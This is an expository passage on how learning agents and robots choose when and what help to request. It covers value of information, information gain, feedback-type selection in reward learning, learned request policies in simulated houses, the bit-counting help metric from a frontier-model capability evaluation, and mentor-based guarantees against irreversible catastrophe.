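Here u is the outcome, a is a plan, m is the answer and c is the cost. The agent doesn't know the answer yet, so the first term averages over every answer it might get, assuming the agent picks the best plan for each one.

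Suppose the cooker is in the kitchen with probability 0.6 and in the pantry with probability 0.4. The robot has time to search only one room, and finding the cooker is worth 10 points. Without help, it searches the kitchen, and its expected score is 6 points. If the owner names the room, it scores 10, so the answer is worth 4 points before any penalty for asking. Decision theorists call this gain the *expected value of perfect information*.

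A hint that names the right room 80% of the time is worth 2 points. The robot does best to go to the room the hint names, which earns 8 points on average. A hint that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing. If it names the pantry, the two rooms become equally likely, so the robot has no reason to change its plan. The colour of the cooker is also worth nothing if the robot can recognize a cooker of any colour.

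The effort of giving help can change the ranking. If the owner has to go and look before naming the room, which deducts 3 points, but can give the 80% hint from memory, which deducts only half a point, the hint has the higher value. It is worth 1.5 points, compared with 1 for naming the room.

Before subtracting its cost, the value of help can't be negative if the agent correctly judges how reliable the answer is, because the agent can ignore an answer that doesn't help. In the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, the models that lost points to malicious advice misjudged its reliability.

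To calculate the value, an agent needs the probability of every answer and a forecast of what it would achieve after each one. A robot in an unfamiliar house rarely has either. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions by how useful their answers were likely to be. Their dataset contained 77,000 posts from three StackExchange forums about computers, and each post came with a clarifying question and its answer. On 500 test posts, the network matched the judgements of human experts significantly more closely than simpler methods did. An agent can also learn what help is worth by trying it, as the next section explains.

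### What an answer reveals

Information gain leaves out the outcome and measures only how much the agent expects to learn. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over everything the agent considers possible and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit of uncertainty and eight make three bits. The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer.

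| Help | Information gain | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|
| The owner names the room | 0.97 bits | 4 |
| A hint that is right 80% of the time | 0.27 bits | 2 |
| A hint that is right 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | 0 |
| The cooker's colour, out of eight equally likely ones | 3 bits | 0 |

A robot that maximized information gain over everything it didn't know would therefore ask about the colour.

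The measure makes more sense when the uncertainty is about what a person wants. The owner of the laundry robot described earlier wants either speed or quiet, with equal probability, so the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the robot asks for a demonstration, the choice model (with β = 1) predicts that the owner will show the hallway or the garden route 76% of the time, and either would reduce the uncertainty to 0.53 bits. The other 24% of the time, the owner would show the kitchen route, which suits both wishes equally and so leaves the uncertainty at one bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.64 bits, so the expected gain from a demonstration is 0.36 bits.

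| Question | Information gain | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Show me a route" | 0.36 bits | 0.58 |
| "Hallway or garden?" | 0.47 bits | 0.76 |
| "Hallway or kitchen?" | 0.16 bits | 0.46 |

The last column assumes that the robot then takes one route. Without help, it would expect a reward of 1 for that route. The question "Hallway or garden?" has a higher information gain than the demonstration because the owner can't answer "the kitchen".

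Both measures rank these three questions in the same order, but the sizes of the differences between them vary by measure. "Hallway or kitchen?" provides a third as much information as "Hallway or garden?" but about 60% as much value.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that information gain also favours questions that people can answer easily. The same quantity can be written as

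H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)],

where w is the person's wish. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the wishes they might have. "Hallway or hallway?" scores zero, because the robot can't predict the answer but the owner can't do better than guess either. An older method, which considers only how unpredictable the answer is, gives this pointless question the highest possible score.

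Bıyık's example is a self-driving car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody could answer it. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier than those chosen by the older method.

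### When bits can stand in for value

The number of bits an answer provides is a fair substitute for its value if everything the agent is uncertain about affects what it should do by a similar amount. Researchers who study reward learning usually set up their problems this way. Their robot is uncertain only about a few weights, such as how much the owner cares about speed, and it will use those weights in many later tasks. Nobody can calculate the value of an answer for tasks that aren't yet known, so it is reasonable to reduce uncertainty about all the weights.

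Measuring help by how much uncertainty it removes fails when a small doubt has large consequences. If there is a 1% chance that someone has left the gate at the top of the stairs open, the robot's uncertainty about the gate is only 0.08 bits. A robot using this measure would choose almost any question about its owner's tastes over one about the gate, even though a fall down the stairs could damage it beyond repair.

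Bits do have one advantage, since they count partial progress that a value calculated one question at a time can miss. The 60% hint has no value on its own because it can't change the robot's plan. But if two such hints, with independent errors, both point to the pantry, the pantry becomes the better choice, so the pair is worth 0.48 points. A robot that considers only the next answer would never ask for the first hint, even though it provides 0.03 bits.

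### Four kinds of question in one calculation

Several research groups had used information gain to choose among questions of one kind, such as comparisons. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) also used it to choose the kind of question. The robot in that paper learns the weights of a reward function and can ask for four types of feedback.

| Type | Possible answers | What the robot infers | Cost |
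|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any path from the robot's position | This path is better than all the others | 20 |
| Correction | Any altered version of a path the robot proposes | The new path is better than the robot's | 15 |
| Comparison | One of two proposed paths | The chosen path is better than the other | 10 |
| Yes-or-no rating | A proposed path is good or bad | "Good" ranks the path above the others, "bad" ranks the others above it | 5 |

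The robot repeats the same steps for each question:

1. It generates a set of random paths from its current position.
2. It holds a set of sample reward functions that represent its current belief. For each of them, it calculates how likely a person with those wishes would be to give each possible answer.
3. From these probabilities, it works out the information gain of every question it could ask and keeps the best one of each type.
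4. It divides each of the four results by the logarithm of the cost and asks the question with the highest score.
5. It refits the sample reward functions to all the answers so far.

All four types use the same set of calculated rewards, which keeps the computation manageable, but corrections are not on quite the same scale as the others. In the printed formulas, the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1 for demonstrations, comparisons and ratings. For corrections, the formula gives each possible new path the probability that it would be chosen over the robot's path in a comparison, and those probabilities can add up to far more than 1. If the software follows this formula, it overstates how informative corrections are.

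Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains. The teacher was a program that never made mistakes. When costs were equal, the robot chose as follows.

| Domain | Weights to learn | Questions the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a list of random weights | 8 | 14 to 18 corrections, then comparisons |
| Controlling a simple mathematical system | 8 | One demonstration, then comparisons |
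| Landing a spacecraft | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons with an occasional demonstration |
| Arranging a pizza | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons |

The researchers had disabled demonstrations in that domain, so the long run of corrections isn't evidence that corrections can beat demonstrations. With the unequal costs, the robot asked for more yes-or-no ratings. It used them at the start of the control problem, midway through weight estimation, and at various points in the landing task.

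On average across the domains, the robot learned more accurate weights and performed its tasks better than robots limited to one type of feedback. It also beat DemPref, an earlier version of the method by Bıyık and colleagues, which always took three demonstrations before asking for comparisons. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting position. A second demonstration from the same position is likely to be almost identical to the first, so it adds very little information.

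Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this advantage to choosing the type of question dynamically. But in three of the four domains, their robot's own pattern was nearly fixed, with one demonstration instead of DemPref's three. DemPref also chose its comparisons by the older method, which can favour unanswerable questions. Some of the gap probably comes from fewer redundant demonstrations and better comparisons, which a fixed plan could also include.

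### How to charge for a question

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost understates how much more some forms of help cost than others. A demonstration costs four times as much as a rating, but log 20 is only 1.86 times log 5. The robot will therefore choose the demonstration if it provides about twice as much information as a rating, even though four ratings would cost the same.

The choice also depends on the unit used to measure cost. Suppose the robot would gain 1 bit of information from its best demonstration, 0.7 bits from its best comparison and 0.5 bits from its best rating. The table shows the resulting scores, calculated with natural logarithms. The highest score in each column is in bold.

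| Question | Information gain | Score with costs of 20, 10 and 5 | Score with costs of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 | Bits per unit of cost, original costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.0 | **0.33** | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Comparison | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Rating | 0.5 | 0.31 | **2.24** | **0.10** |

The costs in the fourth column are the same as those in the third, measured in units four times as large. The change of unit alone switches the robot's choice from a demonstration to a rating. A cost of exactly 1 would make the robot divide by zero, and a cost below 1 would give it a negative score for learning something. Dividing by the cost itself avoids these problems, and a change of unit then alters every score by the same factor. Fitzgerald and colleagues give their costs only as an example, but a designer who replaced them with measured times would have to choose the unit carefully.

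Neither ratio can tell the robot when to stop, because a question that provides any information at all gets a positive score (if its cost is above 1, in the case of the logarithm). Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost instead, so the robot looks for the question with the highest

information gain − cost.

They prove that the robot should stop asking exactly when the best available question scores below zero. The proof relies on overlap between answers. Two answers together are expected to provide at most as much information as the two would separately, as long as neither influences the other. So if no single question provides enough information to justify asking it, no series of questions does either.

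This rule holds for bits but not for the value of help. If each 60% hint deducts 0.1 points, neither is worth requesting alone, but the pair has a net value of 0.28 points, so a robot that applied the stopping rule to points would stop too soon.

Subtraction also requires someone to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth. Bıyık and colleagues used a penalty that favoured questions in which the two options differed mainly in one respect, and they tuned its overall level on 100 simulated users. The robot then stopped asking questions close to the best point in all four simulated tasks. The rule therefore works once the penalty is set, but setting it for real people is a separate problem.

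### Should demonstrations come first?

INQUIRE usually began with a demonstration and then moved on to comparisons. A theorem from Bıyık and colleagues supports that order. If a robot will use both a demonstration and comparisons chosen by information gain, it will learn at least as much by collecting the demonstration first as by collecting it later.

They argue that postponing the demonstration doesn't make it more informative, because the robot has no influence over it. The robot can, however, design comparisons around what it already knows. Suppose it doesn't know whether its owner wants speed or quiet, or whether the owner minds it crossing the rug. If a demonstration shows that the owner wants speed, the robot can use its comparison to ask about the rug. If it had asked first, it might have asked about speed and then learned the same thing again from the demonstration.

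For a single comparison this follows directly, because the robot picks the best question given the demonstration. The proof is less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without looking ahead, and the best first question isn't always part of the best series. The proof treats the questions chosen after the demonstration as at least as good as any others, but Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that choosing questions one at a time by information gain has no theoretical guarantee.

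The order of demonstrations and comparisons made little difference in practice. In four simulated tasks, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, the robot's estimates were slightly but consistently better when the demonstration came first. The researchers used only one demonstration because more would have made the difference very small. Having a demonstration mattered much more than the order. In separate tests with the older way of choosing comparisons, a robot that started with one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without one learned from 20 to 35, depending on the task. Three demonstrations were not always better than one. On a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, the extra ones slowed learning.

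The theorem doesn't determine whether a robot should ask for a demonstration or a comparison when it can have only one. Jeon and colleagues studied that choice in an appendix to the paper that introduced the reward-rational view of feedback. Their simulated robot crossed grids of coloured squares and had to learn how much the person valued red, green and blue. It could make 10 requests, each for a demonstration or a comparison. The researchers measured its performance on four grids it hadn't trained on and averaged the results over 50 sets of true preferences.

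Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons became better later for settling the details. A robot that could use both reached a more accurate estimate than one with only demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions to reach that accuracy than one with only comparisons.

However, two features of the set-up favoured demonstrations. The simulated person never made a mistake, so every demonstration showed the best path. The robot also rated demonstrations by the average number of reward functions that would remain, but comparisons by the number that would remain after the less helpful of the two answers. Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing by information gain, but this experiment used a simpler count of those remaining reward functions.

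### When comparisons reveal more

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, repeated this analysis with simulated people who make mistakes. They calculated the information gain of the best demonstration, the best comparison and the best emergency stop at different levels of reliability (β), using the same β for all three. Demonstrations provided the most information when people were reliable, and comparisons provided the most when they were error-prone.

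A comparison can be better than a demonstration, even though it gives the person only two paths to choose from and a demonstration allows every possible path. The larger set was a disadvantage for the laundry robot because it included the uninformative kitchen route. When there are only two possible wishes, the comparison between hallway and garden is better than a demonstration at every β above zero.

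Demonstrations can be the more useful form of help when there are more wishes to tell apart. Suppose an owner has one of four equally likely wishes. Each wish has its own ideal route, worth 2 to an owner with that wish and 0 to any other owner. Eight ordinary routes are worth 1 to every owner.

| β | Demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0.22 bits | 0.24 bits |
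| 2 | 0.80 bits | 0.44 bits |

At β = 1, about two thirds of demonstrations would show an ordinary route and reveal nothing. A comparison between two ideal routes avoids this, but half the time the owner has neither of the two corresponding wishes and answers at random. As β rises, owners show their ideal route more often, and a single demonstration can then distinguish all four wishes. A comparison can never provide more than one bit, because it has only two answers.

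Ghosal and colleagues give a more general example in an appendix. Its wishes come in opposite pairs, and each wish has one route that expresses it strongly and several cautious routes that express it weakly. The better choice changes from comparisons to demonstrations near β = 1. The exact point depends on the number of cautious routes and the number of things the person might care about, so β = 1 has no special meaning outside the example.

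They conclude that robots shouldn't always ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later. This is consistent with the theorem by Bıyık and colleagues, which assumes that the person will give a demonstration anyway, but it weakens the case for always asking for one. If a person finds the robot hard to steer, the robot may do better to ask for comparisons from the start.

To make that choice, a robot needs a separate estimate of β for each type of feedback. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10), while the robot assumed β = 1 for everything. Learning suffered largely because the robot picked the wrong questions. Correcting β only when the robot interpreted the answers would have left much of the problem.

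A small study with seven people supports this. The researchers made demonstrations difficult by giving the controls "slippery" dynamics, and kept the comparisons easy. They estimated each person's β from tasks with known answers. These estimates improved learning from demonstrations, made little difference for comparisons, and helped especially when the robot could choose between the two. INQUIRE used β = 20 for all four types of help, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest separate values as future work. Ghosal and colleagues left out the time and effort each type takes. A robot for ordinary users would need separate β values and would also have to account for that time and effort.

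### How much selection a model needs

Information gain describes what an agent would learn from a person. Researchers who test language models have also used bits to measure how much a person must help a model before it can finish a task. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini models for abilities such as hacking and self-proliferation. They wanted to know how close a model was to succeeding at tasks it couldn't yet do, which a success rate of zero doesn't measure.

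They therefore divide a task into milestones and test each one separately. If the model never gets past a milestone, a human expert helps it through:

1. Each time the model has to act, it writes several possible continuations.
2. The researchers remove duplicates and sort the rest by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable first.
3. The expert goes down the list and picks the first continuation that they expect to make progress.
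4. If the expert picks number i on the list, the model is charged log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

The first continuation on the list costs 1 bit, the second 2.58, the third 3.58 and the tenth 6.78. The formula comes from assigning each position on the list a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These add up to 1 over an endless list. To estimate how likely the model would be to succeed alone, the researchers multiply the probabilities for all the expert's choices. If the expert picks numbers 1, 1, 3 and 1 in a task of four steps, the model has needed 6.58 bits of help, and its estimated chance of success is

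1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/96.

This method works on almost any task, and it can reveal behaviour that the model would show too rarely for ordinary testing to detect. But the estimated chance of success isn't reliable, because the formula counts even a perfect step as one bit of help, which halves the estimate. If a task takes ten easy steps and the model always gets them right, the expert picks the first continuation every time, but the formula still gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

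No single rule can convert bits into the right probability of success for every task. Adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task can raise its total number of bits to that of a hard task, but the two tasks will still have very different success rates.

The formula also uses only a continuation's position on the list, so the second one counts as 2.58 bits whether the model would write it 40% or 1% of the time. A formula that gave each position half the probability of the one before would assign 3 bits instead of 3.58 to the third continuation and 10 instead of 6.78 to the tenth. The total also depends on the expert, since someone who knows the subject better may recognize a useful step higher up the list. The method gives a single number with no margin of error.

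The expert could judge all the continuations before anyone removes duplicates, which would avoid assigning bits to easy steps. If 10 out of 10 would make progress, the step would count as log₂(10/10) = 0 bits, and if 5 out of 10 would, it would count as log₂(10/5) = 1 bit. The expert would have more to read, and a step that none of the continuations got right would still have no estimate.

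## How does an agent learn from experience which help to ask for?

A robot lost in an unfamiliar house can learn which help to ask for by attempting many tasks, asking for different kinds of help and keeping the habits that led to good results. It can't calculate the value of help in advance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a household robot this way. They kept its task policy, which picks the robot's moves, fixed and trained a second rule, the *request policy*, to decide when to ask for help and which kind to ask for.

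### Five choices and what they cost

At each step, the request policy picks one of five options. The costs in the table are those of the main experiment.

| Choice | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the present situation | The helper describes where the robot is | 0.01 |
| Ask about the goal | The helper describes the current goal more fully | 0.01 |
| Ask for a subgoal | The helper gives the robot a nearer goal to reach first | 0.01 |
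| Act | The robot makes the move its task policy considers most probable | 0.01 |
| Stop | The robot declares its current goal reached | Nothing for a subgoal; for the main goal, the number of moves still separating the robot from it |

A robot that gives up when it is six moves from the rice cooker therefore gets a penalty of 6, the same as for asking 600 questions. With these penalties, a question is worth asking if it reduces the robot's expected final distance from the rice cooker by more than a hundredth of a move.

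The request policy receives the task policy's summary of the task so far and the probability that the task policy currently gives each move. If the task policy gives three doorways equal probability, the request policy can detect this and learn whether asking a question tends to help then.

It learns by a method called *actor-critic*. A separate network, the critic, estimates V, the total cost the robot will incur from the present moment on. After an attempt, the algorithm compares V with C, the cost that actually followed each choice, and moves the request policy's parameters in the direction

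(V − C) × ∇ log ψ(a | b),

where ψ(a | b) is the probability that the request policy makes choice a after history b. Suppose the critic expects a cost of 4 and the robot asks for a subgoal. If the later costs come to only 2.5, V − C is 1.5, and the robot becomes more likely to ask for a subgoal in similar situations. If they come to 6, it becomes less likely to. Later choices and luck also affect C, so the robot needs many attempts before the effect of one request stands out.

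Nguyen and colleagues also used potential-based shaping, with the distance to the current goal as the potential.

### Why the robot doesn't copy people's questions

Many researchers have trained agents to imitate the questions that people ask. These questions may not suit an agent, because how useful a question is depends on what the asker can already do, and an agent's abilities can differ from a person's. For example, people recognize furniture easily, so they rarely ask "What objects are next to me?", but a robot with poor vision may need to ask it.

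An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports this argument. They trained a second request policy for a robot that could carry out any subgoal perfectly. This robot asked for about six subgoals per task and almost never asked about its situation or its goal, whereas the ordinary robot used all three kinds of request. The houses and the penalties were the same for both robots, so example questions that suited one would have suited the other badly.

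Learning from outcomes has drawbacks too. The robot can only choose from three general requests, so it can't ask whether the cooker is behind the left-hand door. Nguyen suggests in his dissertation that an agent could take its list of possible requests from people's questions and then learn by interaction which to use.

The method also needs a lot of practice. Training ran for 50,000 rounds with a batch size of 32. If each batch consisted of 32 attempts, the agent made 1.6 million attempts. At about five requests per attempt, the helper would have answered about eight million questions, which only a program could do. Nguyen lists this inefficiency as a limitation, along with the use of simulated helpers that always cooperate and always understand the request.

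### Training and testing in simulated houses

The experiment used maps made from 3D models of 72 houses. Each map is a network of locations, and a move takes the robot to a neighbouring one. A typical request was to find a mug in a kitchen. The work had three phases:

1. The task policy trained on full descriptions in 36 of the houses.
2. The robot now received only sparse descriptions, and the request policy learned to ask a simulated helper for full ones or for subgoals, in the original houses and 18 new ones.
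3. The robot took three tests with both policies fixed. It started from a new room in a familiar house, looked for a new type of object in a familiar house, or worked in one of 11 houses it had never entered. Each test had between 1,600 and 2,000 tasks.

The person has one particular location in mind, and the robot succeeds only if it stops exactly there. A robot that finds a different mug in a different kitchen fails. A fuller goal description therefore specifies, among other things, which mug the person means.

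For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also tested robots that asked for help according to fixed rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| How the robot asks | New start | New object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 43.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| For a goal description, once at the start | 67.2 | 56.6 | 9.7 |
| For a state description before every move | 77.9 | 30.6 | 4.1 |
| For both | 97.8 | 81.7 | 9.4 |
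| As often as the learned policy, but placed by rule | 78.8 | 68.5 | 12.7 |
| By the learned policy | 85.8 | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| By a learned policy, with an uncooperative helper | 81.1 | 71.2 | 16.1 |
| By a learned policy, with perfect execution of subgoals | 94.3 | 95.1 | 92.6 |

On average, the learned policy asked for 2.1 state descriptions, 1.0 goal descriptions and 1.7 subgoals per task, and made 11.1 moves. It asked about the goal at most once, and only at the first step. It asked for most of its subgoals in the middle of a task, after trying and failing to reach the main goal.

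Nguyen and colleagues report up to a sevenfold gain in success, based on the rise from 3.0% to 19.8% in new houses. The robot still failed about four out of five tasks there, and the last row of the table suggests that most of these failures came from poor execution of subgoals. They also conclude that the ability to ask becomes more helpful as tasks become less familiar, but this is true only when the gain is measured as a ratio. In percentage points, learned requests added 42.4 from new starts, 61.8 with new objects and 16.8 in new houses, the least familiar setting.

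### How much does the choice of request matter?

A robot with a learned request policy could do well just because it gets a lot of help. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues compared the learned policy with a rule that asked about the goal first and then made its other requests at random times. On average, the rule made as many requests of each kind as the learned policy. The learned policy did better by 7.0, 9.7 and 7.1 points in the three tests, which they attribute to the timing of its requests.

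Timing may not be the whole explanation. The learned policy may also have been better at stopping in the right place, since it made that decision itself, while the fixed rules left it to the task policy. The comparison also didn't include a rule that asked for a subgoal at every opportunity. Such a rule might have done well in new houses, where the robots that asked for more subgoals succeeded more often.

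The uncooperative helper tested more directly how much it matters to choose the kind of help. It ignored the robot's request and gave one of the three kinds at random. The request policy trained with this helper could still learn when to ask, but not which kind of help it would get. It made 6.9 requests per task instead of 4.8 and lost 4.7, 7.0 and 3.7 points. These losses are small compared with the gap between any help and none, which was nearly 40 points from new starts. In this experiment, getting help at all mattered much more than getting the right kind, although a random answer would have matched the request about a third of the time.

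### Would it be cheaper to ask every time?

A robot following a simple rule did better from new starting points than one that had learned when to ask. It asked for a goal description and then for a state description before every move, and it succeeded in 97.8% of tasks, 12 percentage points more than the other robot. It also made many more requests, so the learned policy might still have been better overall. The penalties Nguyen and colleagues set for requests allow a rough check.

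| | Learned requests | Always asking for both |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per task | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Moves per task | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| Cost of requests and moves | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Failures from new starts | 14.2% | 2.2% |
| Total cost if each failure ends one move from the goal | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Total cost if each failure ends three moves from the goal | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The extra requests add about 0.07 to the average penalty per task. Each failure adds at least 1, because a robot that fails is at least one move from the goal. If the two robots' failures end equally far from the goal on average, 12 fewer failures in every 100 tasks save at least 0.12 per task, so always asking gives a lower average penalty.

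The assumption could be wrong, because the published averages don't include how far from the goal the failures ended. The learned policy would incur a smaller penalty if its failures all ended one move from the goal and the few failures of the robot that always asked ended more than about three moves away.

The numbers of requests and moves are also averages over all three tests, so the figures for new starts alone may differ, though probably not by enough to change the result. The routes were only five to ten locations long, and a robot that nearly always arrives can't have wandered much. It would have asked for roughly one description per location and one about the goal, or 11 at most. Asking for nothing would then have saved only 0.11.

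With new objects, always asking beat the learned policy by 3.5 points, which makes up for the extra 0.07 only if failures end at least about two moves from the goal. In new houses, the learned policy succeeded twice as often and made fewer requests. Always asking for descriptions is therefore better only where the robot already knows the house.

The robot used a single request policy in all three situations, and it may have been unable to tell at the start which one it was in. Accepting some failures in familiar houses to do better in new ones can be a reasonable compromise. However, the robot also seems to have learned to ask for too many subgoals. Nguyen and colleagues varied how many goals its stack could hold and obtained these success rates on a separate set of tasks.

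| Goals on the stack | New start | New object | New house | State descriptions per task | Subgoals per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no subgoals) | 92.2 | 78.4 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 21.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 (subgoals of subgoals) | 83.2 | 78.6 | 33.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

Deeper stacks helped a lot in new houses. But they lowered success by nine points when the robot started from new locations in familiar houses, even though a robot that could recognize a familiar house would have left the extra option unused. Nguyen and colleagues found that the critic overestimated the value of situations in which the robot had asked for a subgoal. They suspect that the network wasn't expressive enough to represent different stacks.

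The shaping may have made returns harder for the critic to predict. The potential depends on the distance to whichever goal is on top of the stack. If the cooker is eight moves away and the helper proposes a subgoal three moves away, the robot immediately gets a bonus of five for asking. It loses this bonus when it finishes the subgoal and the cooker returns to the top. The total is unaffected, as with any potential-based shaping, but a critic that fails to account for the cooker would include the bonus in its estimate and leave out the later deduction.

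Nguyen and colleagues also varied the penalties for requests and moves. When each penalty was 0.5, the robot stopped at the first step of every task, because a question followed by a move then carried a total penalty of 1, which is the most the robot can gain by getting one move closer. As the penalties fell, the robot made more moves and asked for more subgoals, but it asked for about as many descriptions as before. Its success rate rose most in new houses. The four penalties always changed together, so the experiment doesn't show what the robot would do if only the penalties for requests increased.

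### Learning to ask a helper who may be absent

In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to find objects such as apples and bowls in kitchens. The robot could ask whether the object was in view, and the answer marked the object's exact position in the camera image. It earned 10 points for a successful search and lost 0.01 for every step, whether it moved or asked. The simulated helper was available to answer at any moment, in both training and the tests. An agent that learns with help always available may never learn to manage alone.

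The table gives success rates in familiar kitchens with familiar objects.

| Helper during training | Helper absent in the test | Helper present in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | Not applicable |
| In every attempt | 4.8% | 70.9% |
| In 75% of attempts | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| In 25% of attempts | 40.6% | 51.6% |

The robot that had always had a helper did far worse alone than one that had never had help, probably because it had learned to rely on the marked images instead of recognizing the objects itself. When the helper was present in only some of the attempts, and the robot could tell which, it learned to use help when it was available and to search by itself otherwise.

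This remedy worked less well in unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar objects. When a helper was present in the test, the robot trained with constant help succeeded in 26.3% of searches. The robot trained with help 75% of the time succeeded in only 8.6%, below the 11.9% of a robot that had never had help. Zhang and colleagues had made the robot less dependent on its helper, but also worse at using help where everything was new.

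### When a mistake can't be undone

These robots learned what to ask by failing thousands of times. Each failure lost them a few points at most, and they started afresh on the next attempt. A robot in a real house can't learn to ask about the stairs this way if its first fall destroys it.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied what an agent can guarantee when some mistakes are irreparable. Trial and error can't provide a guarantee, because the agent can only find out whether an untried action is excellent or disastrous by trying it. Practice in a simulator helps, but they argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations it never practised.

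The agent acts for T rounds. In each round it observes a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if the agent takes action a, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds is the product of these numbers, so small risks compound quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

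The agent never observes μ, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All its information about safety comes from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues require two things of it as T grows:

- The gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's must shrink to zero.
- The share of rounds in which the agent asks must also shrink to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

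To learn anything about situations it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some link between them. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. If the owner would let the robot drive down a step 2 centimetres high, for example, the same move should be almost as safe at 2.1 centimetres.

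Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe if the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. For any such agent, there are cases in which its chance of catastrophe approaches 100% even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, small enough to satisfy local generalization, but the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds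 is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must meet one of two conditions.

One condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits the number of mistakes that any sequence of situations can force on a good learner that is told the right answer every time. The other is a finite *VC dimension*, together with situations that don't concentrate too heavily on a few special cases. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Rules of the form "go down the step if it is lower than some height" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts a higher step and refuses a lower one. The construction in the negative result allows every combination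 of actions over ever more sections, so its VC dimension is infinite.

Under either condition, the following algorithm meets both requirements:

1. The agent gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. It picks one of them at random, with heavier policies more likely, and that policy proposes an action.
2. Now and then the agent asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
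3. In every round, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest one on record is too far away, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the similarity check limits the harm when it does. An action the mentor took at distance r can add at most L × r to the risk. The agent uses a stricter similarity threshold for longer tasks, and Plaut and colleagues prove that the total added risk then goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

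The guarantee is only that the agent will not be much more careless than its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be careless too. The guarantee also covers only safety, so a robot that avoids the stairs may still fail to find the rice cooker.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state, and divide the difference in reward into two parts. One part is how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the other is how much worse its actions are in those states. An algorithm with the earlier safety guarantee keeps both parts small, so the agent's average reward per round approaches the mentor's, even if some actions are irreversible and nobody returns the agent to its starting state.

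The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The share of rounds with a question goes to zero, but very slowly when n is large. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only the trend.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Questions in a million rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 |
| 10 | about 530,000 |
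| 100 | about 930,000 |

A full description for Nguyen and colleagues' robot can contain dozens of details, so the robot would ask questions almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

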